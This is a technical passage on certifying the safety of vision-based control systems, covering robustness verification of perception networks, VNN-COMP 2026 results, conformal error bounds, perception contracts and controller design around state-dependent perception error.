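$$q_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}(z) \;\le\; m(z + a) \;\le\; q_{\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)}(z)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = σ, the limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The reason is that shifting a normal distribution by one standard deviation can reduce the probability of an event from 84% to 50% at most. If 84% of the noisy estimates are below 21.1 m before the shift, at least half are still below it afterwards, so the new median can't exceed 21.1 m. If the original median was 20 m and the 16th percentile 19.2 m, then δ is 1.1 m.

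The percentiles come from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds only with some chosen confidence. It still covers the worst shift within the limit, because only the designer's noise is random. The guarantee applies to the median, so the controller has to use the median instead of the network's ordinary estimate. Bounding large shifts also takes many runs. At ε = 3σ, the bounds are the 0.13th and 99.87th percentiles, and only about one run in 740 falls beyond each.

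Image size is a bigger problem. The formula uses the length of the whole shift, which grows with the square root of the number of pixels. In a colour image of 224×224 pixels, changing every value by 1/255 of the brightness range gives a shift of length 1.52. To keep ε = σ, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.5 times the brightness range, and no network could read such an image.

The three methods compare as follows. The second column gives δ for the two-input example with uncertainty 0.1, where the exact value is 0.2.

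| Method | δ in the example | Cost | Network size | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN with branch and bound | 0.2 | From a fraction of a second to many minutes per image | Depends on image size, disturbance size and doubtful neurons | Worst case, for one image |
| Lipschitz constant from layer norms | 0.4 | One calculation for the network | Any, but usually very loose for deep networks | Worst case, for every image |
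| Median smoothing (σ = 0.14) | About 0.28 | Hundreds or thousands of network runs per image | Any that can run often enough | Worst case for the median, with statistical confidence |

Smoothing gives a larger δ than CROWN here because it covers the whole circle around the square of allowed inputs. Linear bound propagation is usually the best choice for a controller that needs a tight worst-case bound on a small image. Rober and colleagues used plain CROWN on the 8×16 taxiing images while the aircraft was moving, and the whole calculation for each control step took 0.032 s.

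### Camera movement, brightness and blur

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel in the image. A ball around the original pixel values therefore models such a change as poorly as it models fog.

The verifier can instead bound the network's output over a range of a physical parameter, such as the angle or the amount of blur. This replaces thousands of pixel inputs with a few parameters and accounts for how the pixels change together. For example, if two neighbouring pixels both brighten by 0.1, a neuron that subtracts one from the other keeps the same value, whereas if each pixel could vary independently by up to 0.1, that value could change by up to 0.2.

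Changes in brightness and contrast are easy to handle because the usual model, which replaces each pixel value z with ψz + φ, is linear in the contrast ψ and the brightness φ. It can therefore be added as a linear layer in front of the network. Blending an image with a blurred copy of itself is also linear in the proportion of the copy. Pixel values do not change linearly with the width of the blur, however, so the verifier has to bound each one above and below with linear functions, as it does for a ReLU.

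Rotations and shifts need such lines too. After a small rotation, each pixel takes its value from a point between several original pixels, and this value follows a curve as the angle changes. DeepG samples the possible angles to find two lines for each pixel, then refines them until they provably enclose the curve between the samples too. Another method, Semantify-NN, builds the transformation into the network and bounds both together, but Estornell and colleagues report that this often gives loose bounds.

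Both methods apply a single transformation to the whole image. Estornell and colleagues instead give each object its own outline and movement, bound each object's pixel values, and then combine the objects as layers. They tested this on simulated images of a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-link arm. A road scene would be much harder, because when a camera moves sideways, near objects shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view.

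MetaRoom, a set of test problems for indoor robots, accounts for depth by using dense 3D scans of rooms to compute what the camera would see from each position. Its certificates cover tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025°. The camera in the earlier example had turned 2° on its mount, 8,000 times as far. Covering every angle up to 2° either way would take 8,000 such certificates for each image, and more if the camera could also tilt. The problems are harder than necessary because they give each pixel an independent range and lose the connection between pixels.

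### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition gives the best picture of the current scale. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools, up from seven listed the year before by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. The winner in both years was α,β-CROWN, which runs the methods described above on a graphics processor. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. These are its results on the problems closest to perception:

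| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | – | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| MetaRoom camera movement | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
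| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Distance estimates from generated images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every property of the largest network, VGG16, but in some of those properties only a single pixel could change. It did not resolve 77 problems on transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, where every pixel could change by 1/255. The percentages for the transformers and the CIFAR-100 networks understate what the tool can do on ordinary images, because the organisers of those sets had removed the problems that plain CROWN could solve.

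Only the aircraft-parts and distance sets in the table involve numerical estimates. Seven tools settled all the aircraft-parts problems, some of which let between 2 and 16 sensor values change by 5% to 40%. The distance networks resemble the braking example, with a generator that produces the image from a distance value and four numbers describing the surroundings. More of their properties turned out to be false than true. The YOLO property requires the network to keep detecting the same object with enough confidence in at least one box, so proving it doesn't give a controller an error bound in metres.

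Manufacturers rarely publish the size of the networks in their vehicles, but published driving networks often have tens of millions of parameters. That size is within the competition's range, so image size is the more serious obstacle. The nuScenes dataset comes from cars with six cameras of 1600×900 pixels, which together produce about 26 million numbers per frame. Shrinking each image to a quarter of its width and height would still leave 1.6 million, 200 times as many as the simplified YOLO detector receives. The Collins Aerospace network is the only one in the table with an input of about that size, and all six of its properties were false, so the competition includes no proof at that scale.

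Time is another obstacle. Each CIFAR-100 problem had a time limit of 100 seconds, while the braking car takes a new image every 0.05 seconds. Longer limits help only during design, when engineers can certify chosen images in advance.

Networks that are easier to certify also tend to be less accurate. For one of the 2026 problem sets, the organisers trained image classifiers specifically to make proofs possible. One network, trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255, classified 83.5% of undisturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% as both correct and stable. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Disturbances of this size are not unrealistically large, since the taxiing aircraft in Julian and colleagues' search left the runway at a limit of 0.028, or about 7/255.

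A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. The organisers penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that set contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problems. Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, had no penalties in the main track, although Claude Code wrote it over two months.

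Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the network in the vehicle rounds its numbers, and the result can depend on the processor and the order of the calculations. PyRAT, which came third, can allow for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would also help a manufacturer justify relying on a certificate.

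### Sensitivity is not correctness

A robustness certificate limits how much a disturbance can change a network's output, but it doesn't show that the undisturbed output is correct. A network that always outputs zero is perfectly robust, with δ = 0 for every disturbance. If an aircraft used it for steering, the network would report that the aircraft was straight and on the centreline even as it drifted off the runway. Similarly, if a braking network estimates that an obstacle is 20 m away when it is 12 m away, the vehicle could brake too late even with a proof that noise can move the estimate by at most 0.3 m.

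Results for classifiers can hide this problem because certified accuracy counts only images that the network also labels correctly. A certificate for a new image from a vehicle's camera does not show that the network's output is correct, so the error on clean inputs still needs its own bound.

Reducing δ can also make the clean-input error worse. Suppose two images show an obstacle at 20 m and at 22 m, and no pixel differs between them by more than ε. A network that estimates both distances correctly must have a δ of at least 2 m. Training it to ignore such small changes would reduce δ but bring the two estimates closer together, so at least one would be wrong. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can make the first scene look exactly like the second, so any estimate based on that image alone will be wrong by at least 1 m in one of the two cases.

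## Bounding the gap between the estimate and the true state

No proof about the network alone can bound the clean-input error. For the braking car, engineers have to drive towards obstacles, measure the true distance with a more accurate instrument, and record the error in the network's estimate. They also need a reason to believe that errors on the next drive will resemble the recorded ones.

Researchers mainly bound the gap between the estimate and the true state in two ways. Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. A perception contract specifies which estimates the controller can tolerate in each state, and engineers use recorded data to check that the network's estimates stay within that set.

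### Conformal prediction

The method needs calibration runs that played no part in training the network. It has four steps.

1. Complete n calibration runs and record the true states and the estimates.
2. Give each run a score, such as the largest error that occurred in it.
3. Choose an acceptable failure probability α.
4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the bound E, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up:

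$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad P(\text{score of a new run} \le E) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

Suppose the largest errors in nine runs of the braking car were 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 3.2 m. For α = 0.2, k is 8 and the bound is 1.9 m.

The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the ten scores (nine old and one new) is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. This argument works for any network and any distribution of errors.

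A stricter target needs more runs. With α = 0.1, the bound rises to 3.2 m. With α = 0.05, k is 10, but there is no tenth calibration score, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires at least 19 runs at 95% and at least 999 at 99.9%.

The 80% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. In this example, about 7% of those sets would give a bound that covers fewer than 60% of new runs. To guard against such a set, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) reduces the allowed miss rate α by √(ln(1/c)/(2n)), where n is the number of calibration runs and c is the acceptable chance that the bound still misses more than the original α of new runs. With n = 400, α = 0.15 and c = 0.01, the calibration has to use a miss rate of 0.074, about half the original.

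### Frames, runs and states

Frames from the same run are not exchangeable, because an error in one frame tends to persist in the next. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) therefore treats a whole run as one sample and uses its largest error as the score. The errors within a run can then depend on each other in any way. The bound covers only the moments when the system takes a reading, so the paper adds a term for how much the error can grow between readings. For the braking car at 20 m/s, that growth is up to 1 m.

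Earlier work gave guarantees for each control update. Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, introduced the method to perception-based control. In their simulation, a one-tenth-scale car drove along a corridor 1.5 m wide, and a network estimated its position and heading from 64 noisy lidar distances. They laid a grid over the possible states, collected many readings at each grid point j and computed a separate conformal bound E_j there. For the states in between, they added a margin:

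$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \;\le\; \max_j E_j + (L_p L_q + 1)\,r$$

Here r is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L_q and L_p are Lipschitz constants of the sensor and the perception map. Moving the car by r changes the true state by r and the estimate by at most L_p L_q r, so the error can grow by at most r + L_p L_q r. In the simulation, the researchers estimated these constants by sampling, so the margin is plausible but not proven.

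With α = 0.25, the bound was 0.34 m. A controller that allowed for this error was safe in 93% of 30-second runs, compared with 16% for one that used the estimate without allowing for error. The theorem guarantees a much lower probability of safety, only (1 − α)^m over m control updates. Yang and colleagues' controller allowed for a total deviation of 0.35 m, so it had to update before the car could move the remaining 0.01 m, which takes about 7 milliseconds at top speed. A 30-second run could therefore need more than 4,000 updates, and 0.75 to that power is practically zero, so the theorem does not explain the encouraging test result.

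In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) also calibrate for each observation. They apply the resulting sets of possible states to a system that guides aircraft on taxiways.

Even a guarantee for whole runs can allow the network to fail every time in one place. If 5% of runs pass through a junction where the network always fails, a 95% guarantee can still hold as long as the network doesn't fail elsewhere. Engineers can calibrate separately for each region, but this takes much more data. If a run crosses ten regions and the total failure probability must stay below 5%, an equal split allows each region 0.5%, which requires at least 199 calibration runs per region.

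A less demanding option is to divide each error by its expected size in that state before taking the largest result. For the braking car, this might give a bound of 10% of the distance, which is 2 m at a distance of 20 m and 0.5 m at 5 m. The bound is tighter where the car has less room, but the probability still applies to whole runs, not to each state. Geng and colleagues also use bounds that vary with the state, and other methods make the bound grow with distance from the training data.

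### How a new controller invalidates the bound

Exchangeability requires that the same process produce the calibration runs and the new run. Using the bound can break this condition. If engineers calibrate with one controller and build the resulting bound into a more cautious one, the new controller takes the vehicle to different places, where the network's errors may be larger.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which this makes a safe system fail in every run. The errors come from a model of the plant instead of from perception, but they depend on the controller in the same way. The state is a single number x that must not fall below zero. In the engineers' model, a command u changes x at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, which has the opposite sign. Under a constant command of −0.3, x rises and every run is safe. Calibrating on two-second runs with a 90% coverage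 target (α = 0.1) gives an error bound of 1.34. A controller that uses the model and allows for this error applies a large positive command to keep x away from zero, but the command drives x below zero. Every run is now unsafe, and the error exceeds the bound in all of them.

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem on a real perception system. A four-legged robot had to cross an 8 × 8 m room without hitting chairs. A pretrained network drew boxes around the chairs, and the researchers enlarged the boxes by a conformal margin, aiming for safety in 85% of new rooms. When they calibrated on errors averaged over the robot's possible positions, the margin was only 0.02 m. With this margin, the robot mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

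They score each calibration room by the worst error from any position in it, so the score does not depend on where a controller takes the robot. In practice, they check only a fixed sample of positions. With this score, the margin rose to 0.73 m on every side of a box, and the robot was safe in 90% of 30 trials. That result is consistent with the 85% target, but with so few trials it is also consistent with a true rate as low as 74%. Boxes this large could block most routes through a room, so the robot treats space as occupied only if it lies inside the boxes from every viewpoint so far. The guarantee requires stationary obstacles and new rooms that resemble the calibration rooms.

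Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead change the controller gradually and recalibrate after each change. If the current controller allows for an error of r_old, and runs with it give a conformal bound E, the new allowance must satisfy

$$r_{\text{new}} \;\ge\; E + \kappa\,|r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}|$$

where κ limits how much the errors can grow for each unit of change in the allowance. With r_old = 2 m, E = 1 m and κ = 0.25, the smallest valid allowance is 1.2 m. Every round needs new runs with known true states. The theoretical value of κ also grows exponentially with the length of the run, so the method may be too cautious for long journeys. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar correction for systems of several agents.

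### Repairs for changed conditions

The weather can break exchangeability too. If engineers know how conditions will change, they can weight the calibration runs to compensate. Suppose 5% of the calibration runs were foggy but 20% of journeys will be. Each foggy run then gets a weight of 4 and each clear run a weight of 0.84. Weighting cannot account for fog if none of the calibration runs were foggy. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes how researchers have extended weighting from fixed changes to changes that a learning controller itself causes. The weights are ratios of probabilities, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that these methods have been limited in practice because such quantities are hard to evaluate, especially for high-dimensional data.

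Robust conformal prediction needs only a limit on how much the data distribution changes. If no event becomes more or less likely by more than 5 percentage points, a bound that covers 95% of runs under the old conditions covers at least 90% under the new ones. Keeping the original coverage requires a wider bound, which becomes infinite if the change could be as large as the allowed failure rate α. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, suggests this method for the gap between simulation and reality. Someone still has to justify the limit, which is difficult for weather and impossible for an attacker who can choose any disturbance.

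Adaptive conformal inference needs no such limit, because it adjusts the bound during operation. After each step t it updates the failure probability it uses:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here err_t is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. A failure lowers α_t and widens the next bound. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares the two approaches and notes that the adaptive one can handle any shift, while the robust one gives a slightly stronger guarantee when its assumptions hold.

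The adaptive guarantee concerns the long-run average, so it suits braking poorly. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each success raises α_t by 0.01 and each failure lowers it by 0.04. If the bound holds for the first two seconds of the braking example, α_t rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The bound could then fail in 15 consecutive frames before the method made it infinite. At 20 m/s, the car would travel 15 m in that time.

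The update also requires the true answer after every step, which a vehicle rarely has. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, avoid this requirement by comparing a learned safety score with a revised score one step later. In a simulated navigation task, unsafe steps fell from 140 per 1,000 with a fixed threshold to 20 at the strictest setting, while average goals reached fell from 1.16 to 0.80. The learned score determined which steps counted as unsafe, so these figures do not directly measure collisions.

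### Perception contracts

A conformal bound treats all errors of the same size alike, but a controller may tolerate a large error in one direction and not in the other. A perception contract can represent this. It assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of allowed estimates. Miao and colleagues define a contract by two conditions, which in the notation used here are:

$$\text{Conformance:}\quad p(q(x,\xi)) \in M(x) \;\text{ for every } x \in R \text{ and } \xi \in \Xi$$

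$$\text{Correctness:}\quad f(x, K(\hat{x})) \in R \;\text{ for every } x \in R \text{ and } \hat{x} \in M(x)$$

R is an invariant set inside the safe set, and Ξ is a stated set of environmental conditions. The vehicle stays in R if the network gives only allowed estimates and every allowed estimate leads to a command that keeps the state in R. If there are physical disturbances such as wind, correctness must also hold for all of them.

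Engineers can prove correctness, which involves only the plant and the controller, but they can only test conformance on data because it involves the real sensor, which no formula describes.

One way to derive a contract is to work backwards from the invariant set. Suppose an aircraft has to stay within 2 m of the centreline and its controller removes half of the estimated deviation at each step. If the true position is y and the estimate ŷ, the next position is y − 0.5ŷ. It lies between −2 m and 2 m exactly when

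$$2y - 4 \;\le\; \hat{y} \;\le\; 2y + 4$$

When the aircraft is on the centreline, the contract allows any estimate from −4 m to 4 m. When the aircraft is 2 m to the right, the contract allows 0 m to 8 m, so the network can overestimate the deviation by 6 m but underestimate it by only 2 m. A single limit on the size of the error would have to be 2 m everywhere and would reject many harmless estimates.

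To check conformance, engineers compare the contract with recorded pairs of true states and estimates. If some estimates fall outside the contract, engineers can improve the network, redesign the controller or exclude the conditions that caused the violations. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) partly automates this process for vision-based aircraft landing. Its algorithm adjusts the contract using both the data and the safety requirement, and returns either a counterexample or a set of states and environmental conditions in which the system meets the requirement.

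The two approaches can also be combined. A conformal bound E defines a simple contract that allows every estimate within E of the true state, and the calibration gives the probability that the perception system meets the contract. Engineers still have to prove that the controller is safe for all those estimates.

### Inverse contracts

A vehicle can't look up M(x) while driving, because it doesn't know x. An inverse contract gives the set of true states that could have produced a given estimate:

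$$M^{-1}(\hat{x}) = \{x : \hat{x} \in M(x)\}$$

If a network's distance estimates are always within 10% of the true distance, an estimate of 20 m means the obstacle is between 18.2 and 22.2 m away. A cautious controller would brake as if the obstacle were 18.2 m away.

Engineers can also learn the inverse directly. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a network to predict an ellipsoid of possible true values for each estimate. The training penalised ellipsoids that missed the true value or were unnecessarily large. A quadcopter using the ellipsoids landed safely on a pad whose position it estimated from camera images, while a version without them did not. The true position was outside the ellipsoid in fewer than 0.2% of test cases.

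They also proved a bound on the failure rate for new data from the same source, but it is loose for large networks. One term is proportional to the square root of the ratio of parameters to samples. Even with favourable constants, this term falls below 1 only when there are more than 144 samples per parameter. Conformal prediction, which would enlarge all the ellipsoids by a factor calibrated on separate samples, could give a useful guarantee with much less data.

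If a network gives the same estimate in two very different states, the inverse contract has to include both, and there may be no command that is safe in both. When there is none, the 2022 method of Sun and colleagues fails to find a controller and lists the estimates responsible, which helps the designer decide where to improve the perception system.

### Correcting perception in simulated fog and rain

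Miao and colleagues tested an inverse contract on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. Two networks estimated the distance to the vehicle ahead, the offset from the lane centre and the heading. The 54 scenarios combined three stretches of road, six weather conditions and three controllers. The researchers chose extreme fog and rain for five of the weather conditions, so the results do not show how often such a car would fail in normal use.

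All 54 scenarios were safe with perfect perception. With the real networks, the nine in clear weather were still safe, but the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 in fog and rain.

The inverse contract is a Bayesian neural network trained on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states from three hours of simulated driving. The network's parameters are random, so running it repeatedly on one estimate gives a range of possible true states. The correction module picks the riskiest of these states and passes it to the controller. Safety then follows if the contract conforms and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second assumption is natural for braking, since braking hard enough for an obstacle at 18 m is also hard enough for one at 22 m. It is more doubtful for steering, because a command that brings a car back from the left edge of the lane could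 take a car nearer the center over the right edge.

The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73%). In those 33, the car took 2.8% longer on average to finish than with perfect perception, so the correction did not just stop the car or slow it to a crawl. In the logs of the other 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the set given by the inverse contract. On test data, the set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases.

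The results also varied between controllers. In fog and rain, the correction worked in all 15 scenarios with one controller, in 12 with another and in only six with the third. The study's data came from runs with a safe controller, so the contract may have been less accurate in the states that the other controllers reached. The controllers may also differ in how well they tolerate errors, and the study does not separate these explanations.

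### The objection that disturbances change the conditions

Both methods use past data to predict future errors, but a disturbance can make the future different from the past. *Refining Perception Contracts* acknowledges that its approach makes sense only if the distribution of conditions stays the same in operation. This objection is serious, but it has partial answers.

Engineers can include expected disturbances such as fog in the calibration data, but they should then calibrate separately for each condition. If 5% of the runs are foggy and a single bound has to hold in 95% of all runs, it could fail in every foggy run and still meet the target. Separate bounds avoid this, but the vehicle must detect which condition it is in.

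An attacker's choices do not follow a distribution that engineers can sample, but for small pixel changes they can add a proven δ to the calibrated bound E. The sum covers every attack within the pixel limit, as long as E still holds during the attack. In undisturbed runs, the taxiing aircraft stays near the centreline, but an attack can push it 8 m to one side, to a position that no calibration run reached. The clean-input error there may exceed E. The calibration therefore has to cover every position the aircraft could reach under attack, as in Dixit and colleagues' method.

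With a contract, only part of the safety argument depends on the operating conditions. The proof of correctness covers the plant and the controller, so it remains valid in fog if the fog affects only perception. Engineers can test in a fog chamber whether the network still satisfies the same contract. In the aircraft example, an estimate of −1 m when the aircraft is 2 m to the right breaks the contract in any weather. But engineers can test only the conditions they have thought of. In other conditions, the vehicle has to detect during operation that its readings have become unusual.

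## Designing a controller around an error that depends on the state

A perception network is usually most accurate near the states covered by its training data. If all the training images for the taxiing aircraft come from within 2 m of the centreline, the network may work well there and badly 8 m out. This makes the safety argument circular, because the aircraft stays near the centreline only if the estimates are accurate, and they are accurate only if it stays there.

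A single error bound for the whole runway would avoid the circularity, but it would have to be as large as the worst error anywhere on it. Dean and colleagues use a less conservative bound for plants with known linear dynamics. Their bound grows with distance from the training data, and they design the controller to keep that distance small.

### Two inequalities

Let d be the vehicle's greatest distance from the training data during a run, and e the greatest perception error. The argument rests on two inequalities:

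$$e \;\le\; S\,d + R_0, \qquad d \;\le\; a + \varphi\,e$$

The first describes the perception system. R₀ is the largest error at the training points, and the slope bound S limits how much the error can grow with each metre from them. S only has to hold within a radius r of the training data.

The second describes the control loop. The distance a is how far the vehicle would stray from the training data even with perfect perception, because of wind or a route that differs from the training routes. The sensitivity φ is the largest deviation that a sequence of perception errors of up to 1 m can cause.

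As an example of φ, take a vehicle whose deviation x from its path grows by 10% per step if nothing corrects it. Its controller subtracts 20% of the estimated deviation at each step:

$$x(k+1) = 1.1\,x(k) - 0.2\,\hat{x}(k) = 0.9\,x(k) - 0.2\,e(k)$$

An error of 1 m pushes the vehicle 0.2 m sideways, and the loop then removes a tenth of the deviation per step. If every error is 1 m in the same direction, the deviation approaches 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 2 m, so φ is 2.

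Substituting each inequality into the other gives

$$d \;\le\; \frac{a + \varphi R_0}{1 - S\varphi}, \qquad e \;\le\; \frac{S a + R_0}{1 - S\varphi}$$

These bounds hold if Sφ is less than 1 and the bound on d is no larger than r.

The reasoning isn't circular, because the vehicle's position at any step depends only on earlier errors. The vehicle starts within a distance a of the training data, so the first error is within its bound. If all the errors so far have been within the bound, the next position is within its bound, so the next error is also within its bound.

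### A worked example

If S = 0.2, R₀ = 0.1 m, a = 0.5 m, φ = 2 and r = 2 m, then 1 − Sφ = 0.6. The vehicle stays within 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 m of the training data, and the perception error is at most 0.2/0.6 = 0.33 m. Since 1.17 m is less than r, the guarantee holds.

The December 2019 preprint and Dean's dissertation *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems* (2021), which restates the theorem, both give the numerator of the error bound as a + R₀, but the steps of the proof lead to Sa + R₀. The printed bound is too small when S is above 1, and valid but loose when S is below 1. In this example it would be 1 m instead of 0.33 m.

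The theorem assumes that each state produces exactly one image, so it does not directly cover a disturbed reading. Dean and colleagues remark that many of their results extend to any noise that can move the network's output only by a limited amount. A robustness certificate supplies such a limit, δ. Adding it to R₀ is a direct extension of the theorem:

$$d \;\le\; \frac{a + \varphi\,(R_0 + \delta)}{1 - S\varphi}$$

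Setting the right-hand side equal to r gives the largest disturbance-induced error the loop can tolerate:

$$\delta_{\max} = \frac{r - a}{\varphi} - S r - R_0$$

In the example this is 0.75 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.25 m. A disturbance of that size raises the bound on the perception error by 0.42 m, from 0.33 m to 0.75 m. The increase is larger than δ because the disturbance also pushes the vehicle to places where the network is less accurate.

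The tolerance falls quickly as the loop becomes more sensitive:

| φ | Largest distance from the training data, undisturbed | Largest perception error, undisturbed | Largest tolerable δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 m | 0.25 m | 1.00 m |
| 2 | 1.17 m | 0.33 m | 0.25 m |
| 3 | 2.00 m | 0.50 m | 0 |
| 4 | No guarantee | No guarantee | None |

At φ = 4, Sφ is still only 0.8, but the formula for d gives 4.5 m, far beyond the 2 m within which the slope bound holds. The vehicle could leave that range after three rounds of the feedback loop. At 0.5 m from the training data, the error can be 0.2 m, which can push the vehicle out to 1.3 m. There the error can be 0.36 m, which can push it out to 1.94 m, and the next round can push it past 2 m.

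The value of δ has to hold for every image within r of the training data that the vehicle could receive, not only for the training images.

### Where the slope bound comes from

S is the hardest of these numbers to justify, because it depends on the sensor as well as the network. Dean and colleagues estimate it from a second dataset, with many samples around each training point. They calculate how much the error changes per metre between each sample and its training point, and take the largest value, Ŝ. The true maximum may lie between samples, so they add a margin:

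$$S \;\le\; \hat{S}\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}\right) + \frac{L\,\varepsilon}{\tau}$$

Here every state within r of a training point is within ε of some sample, L is a Lipschitz constant for the error, and the steepest slope occurs more than τ from the training point. If Ŝ = 0.15, ε = 0.1 m, τ = 1 m and L = 0.35, then S is at most 0.2.

With r = 2 m and ε = 0.1 m, a grid needs 400 samples around each training point if two state variables matter, and 160,000 if four do. Taking more samples reduces the margin but doesn't verify the values of L and τ. Dean later concluded that assuming these smoothness properties is no more natural than assuming S itself, and treated S as an assumption about the problem.

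Like a conformal bound, the assumption covers only the conditions in which engineers collected the data. Even in those conditions, the assumption can fail when a building suddenly blocks the camera's view, because the error then jumps instead of growing gradually.

### Sensitivity against tracking

A controller that reacts less to its measurements also reacts less to their errors, which reduces φ. But it reacts less to real changes too, so it follows its route less closely, which increases a.

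For a vehicle following a series of waypoints, Dean and colleagues bound a by ΔT + r_ref. Δ is the largest distance between successive waypoints, T is the largest tracking error for each metre of that distance, and r_ref is how far the route lies from the training data. The condition for the guarantee becomes

$$\left(S + \frac{R_0}{r}\right)\varphi + \frac{\Delta\,T + r_{\text{ref}}}{r} \;\le\; 1$$

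In the worked example, a = 0.5 m could come from Δ = 0.1 m, T = 3 and r_ref = 0.2 m. If a gentler controller halves φ to 1 but raises T to 10, then a rises to 1.2 m, and the vehicle can stray 1.63 m from the training data instead of 1.17 m. The tolerable δ rises only from 0.25 m to 0.30 m, so the gentler controller gives up a lot of accuracy for a small gain in robustness. A better network or more training data would relax the condition without losing accuracy.

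Designers usually choose the controller's gains first and then calculate how the loop responds. The sensitivities depend on the gains in a complicated way, so it is hard to find gains that satisfy the condition. Dean and colleagues use system level synthesis, in which the unknowns are the loop's responses to errors and disturbances. The plant's dynamics impose linear equations on these responses, and the condition above is a convex constraint on them. A standard solver can therefore find a good controller that satisfies the condition, if there is one, and the designer can then calculate the gains from the responses.

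A suitable controller may not exist, because a plant that is hard to stabilise sets a lower limit on φ. No linear controller can bring φ below 1.1 for the example vehicle, whose deviation grows by 10% per step. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, found that such fundamental limits also affect the data needs and performance of learned controllers that rely on visual estimates.

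### Whether the condition is too strict

Dean and colleagues show that this worst-case condition is no stricter than necessary for a class of loops in which a constant error is the most harmful. They consider a vehicle returning to a target state where perception is perfect, so the condition reduces to Sφ < 1. If Sφ is 1 or more, some error function with slope S prevents the vehicle from settling at the target.

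The example vehicle belongs to this class. Its φ is 2, so S has to be below 0.5. If the network reports only half of the true deviation, S is exactly 0.5. The controller then removes 10% of the true deviation at each step, which cancels the 10% growth, so the vehicle never returns to its path. If the network reported even less, the deviation would keep growing.

If engineers know only S about the error, they cannot relax the condition for these loops. But a network that outputs 1.5 times the true deviation also has S = 0.5, and it brings the vehicle back faster than perfect perception would. Engineers who also know the direction of the errors may therefore be able to guarantee more, as with the one-sided limits in a perception contract.

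### Experiments with images

Dean and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of image: synthetic 64×64-pixel pictures of a blurry white circle on a black background, and 800×600-pixel dashboard views from the driving simulator CARLA. In both cases the controller had to follow a repeating path. The plant was a double integrator, in which commands change the velocity and the velocity changes the position, independently in each direction. This is much simpler than a real car, which can't move sideways.

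A linear perception map was enough for the circle. The experiments with driving images used a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images, and a visual odometry system that matches features in the current image with those in about 200 stored images from known positions. In all three cases, the measured error grew with distance from the training data roughly as assumed in the slope bound.

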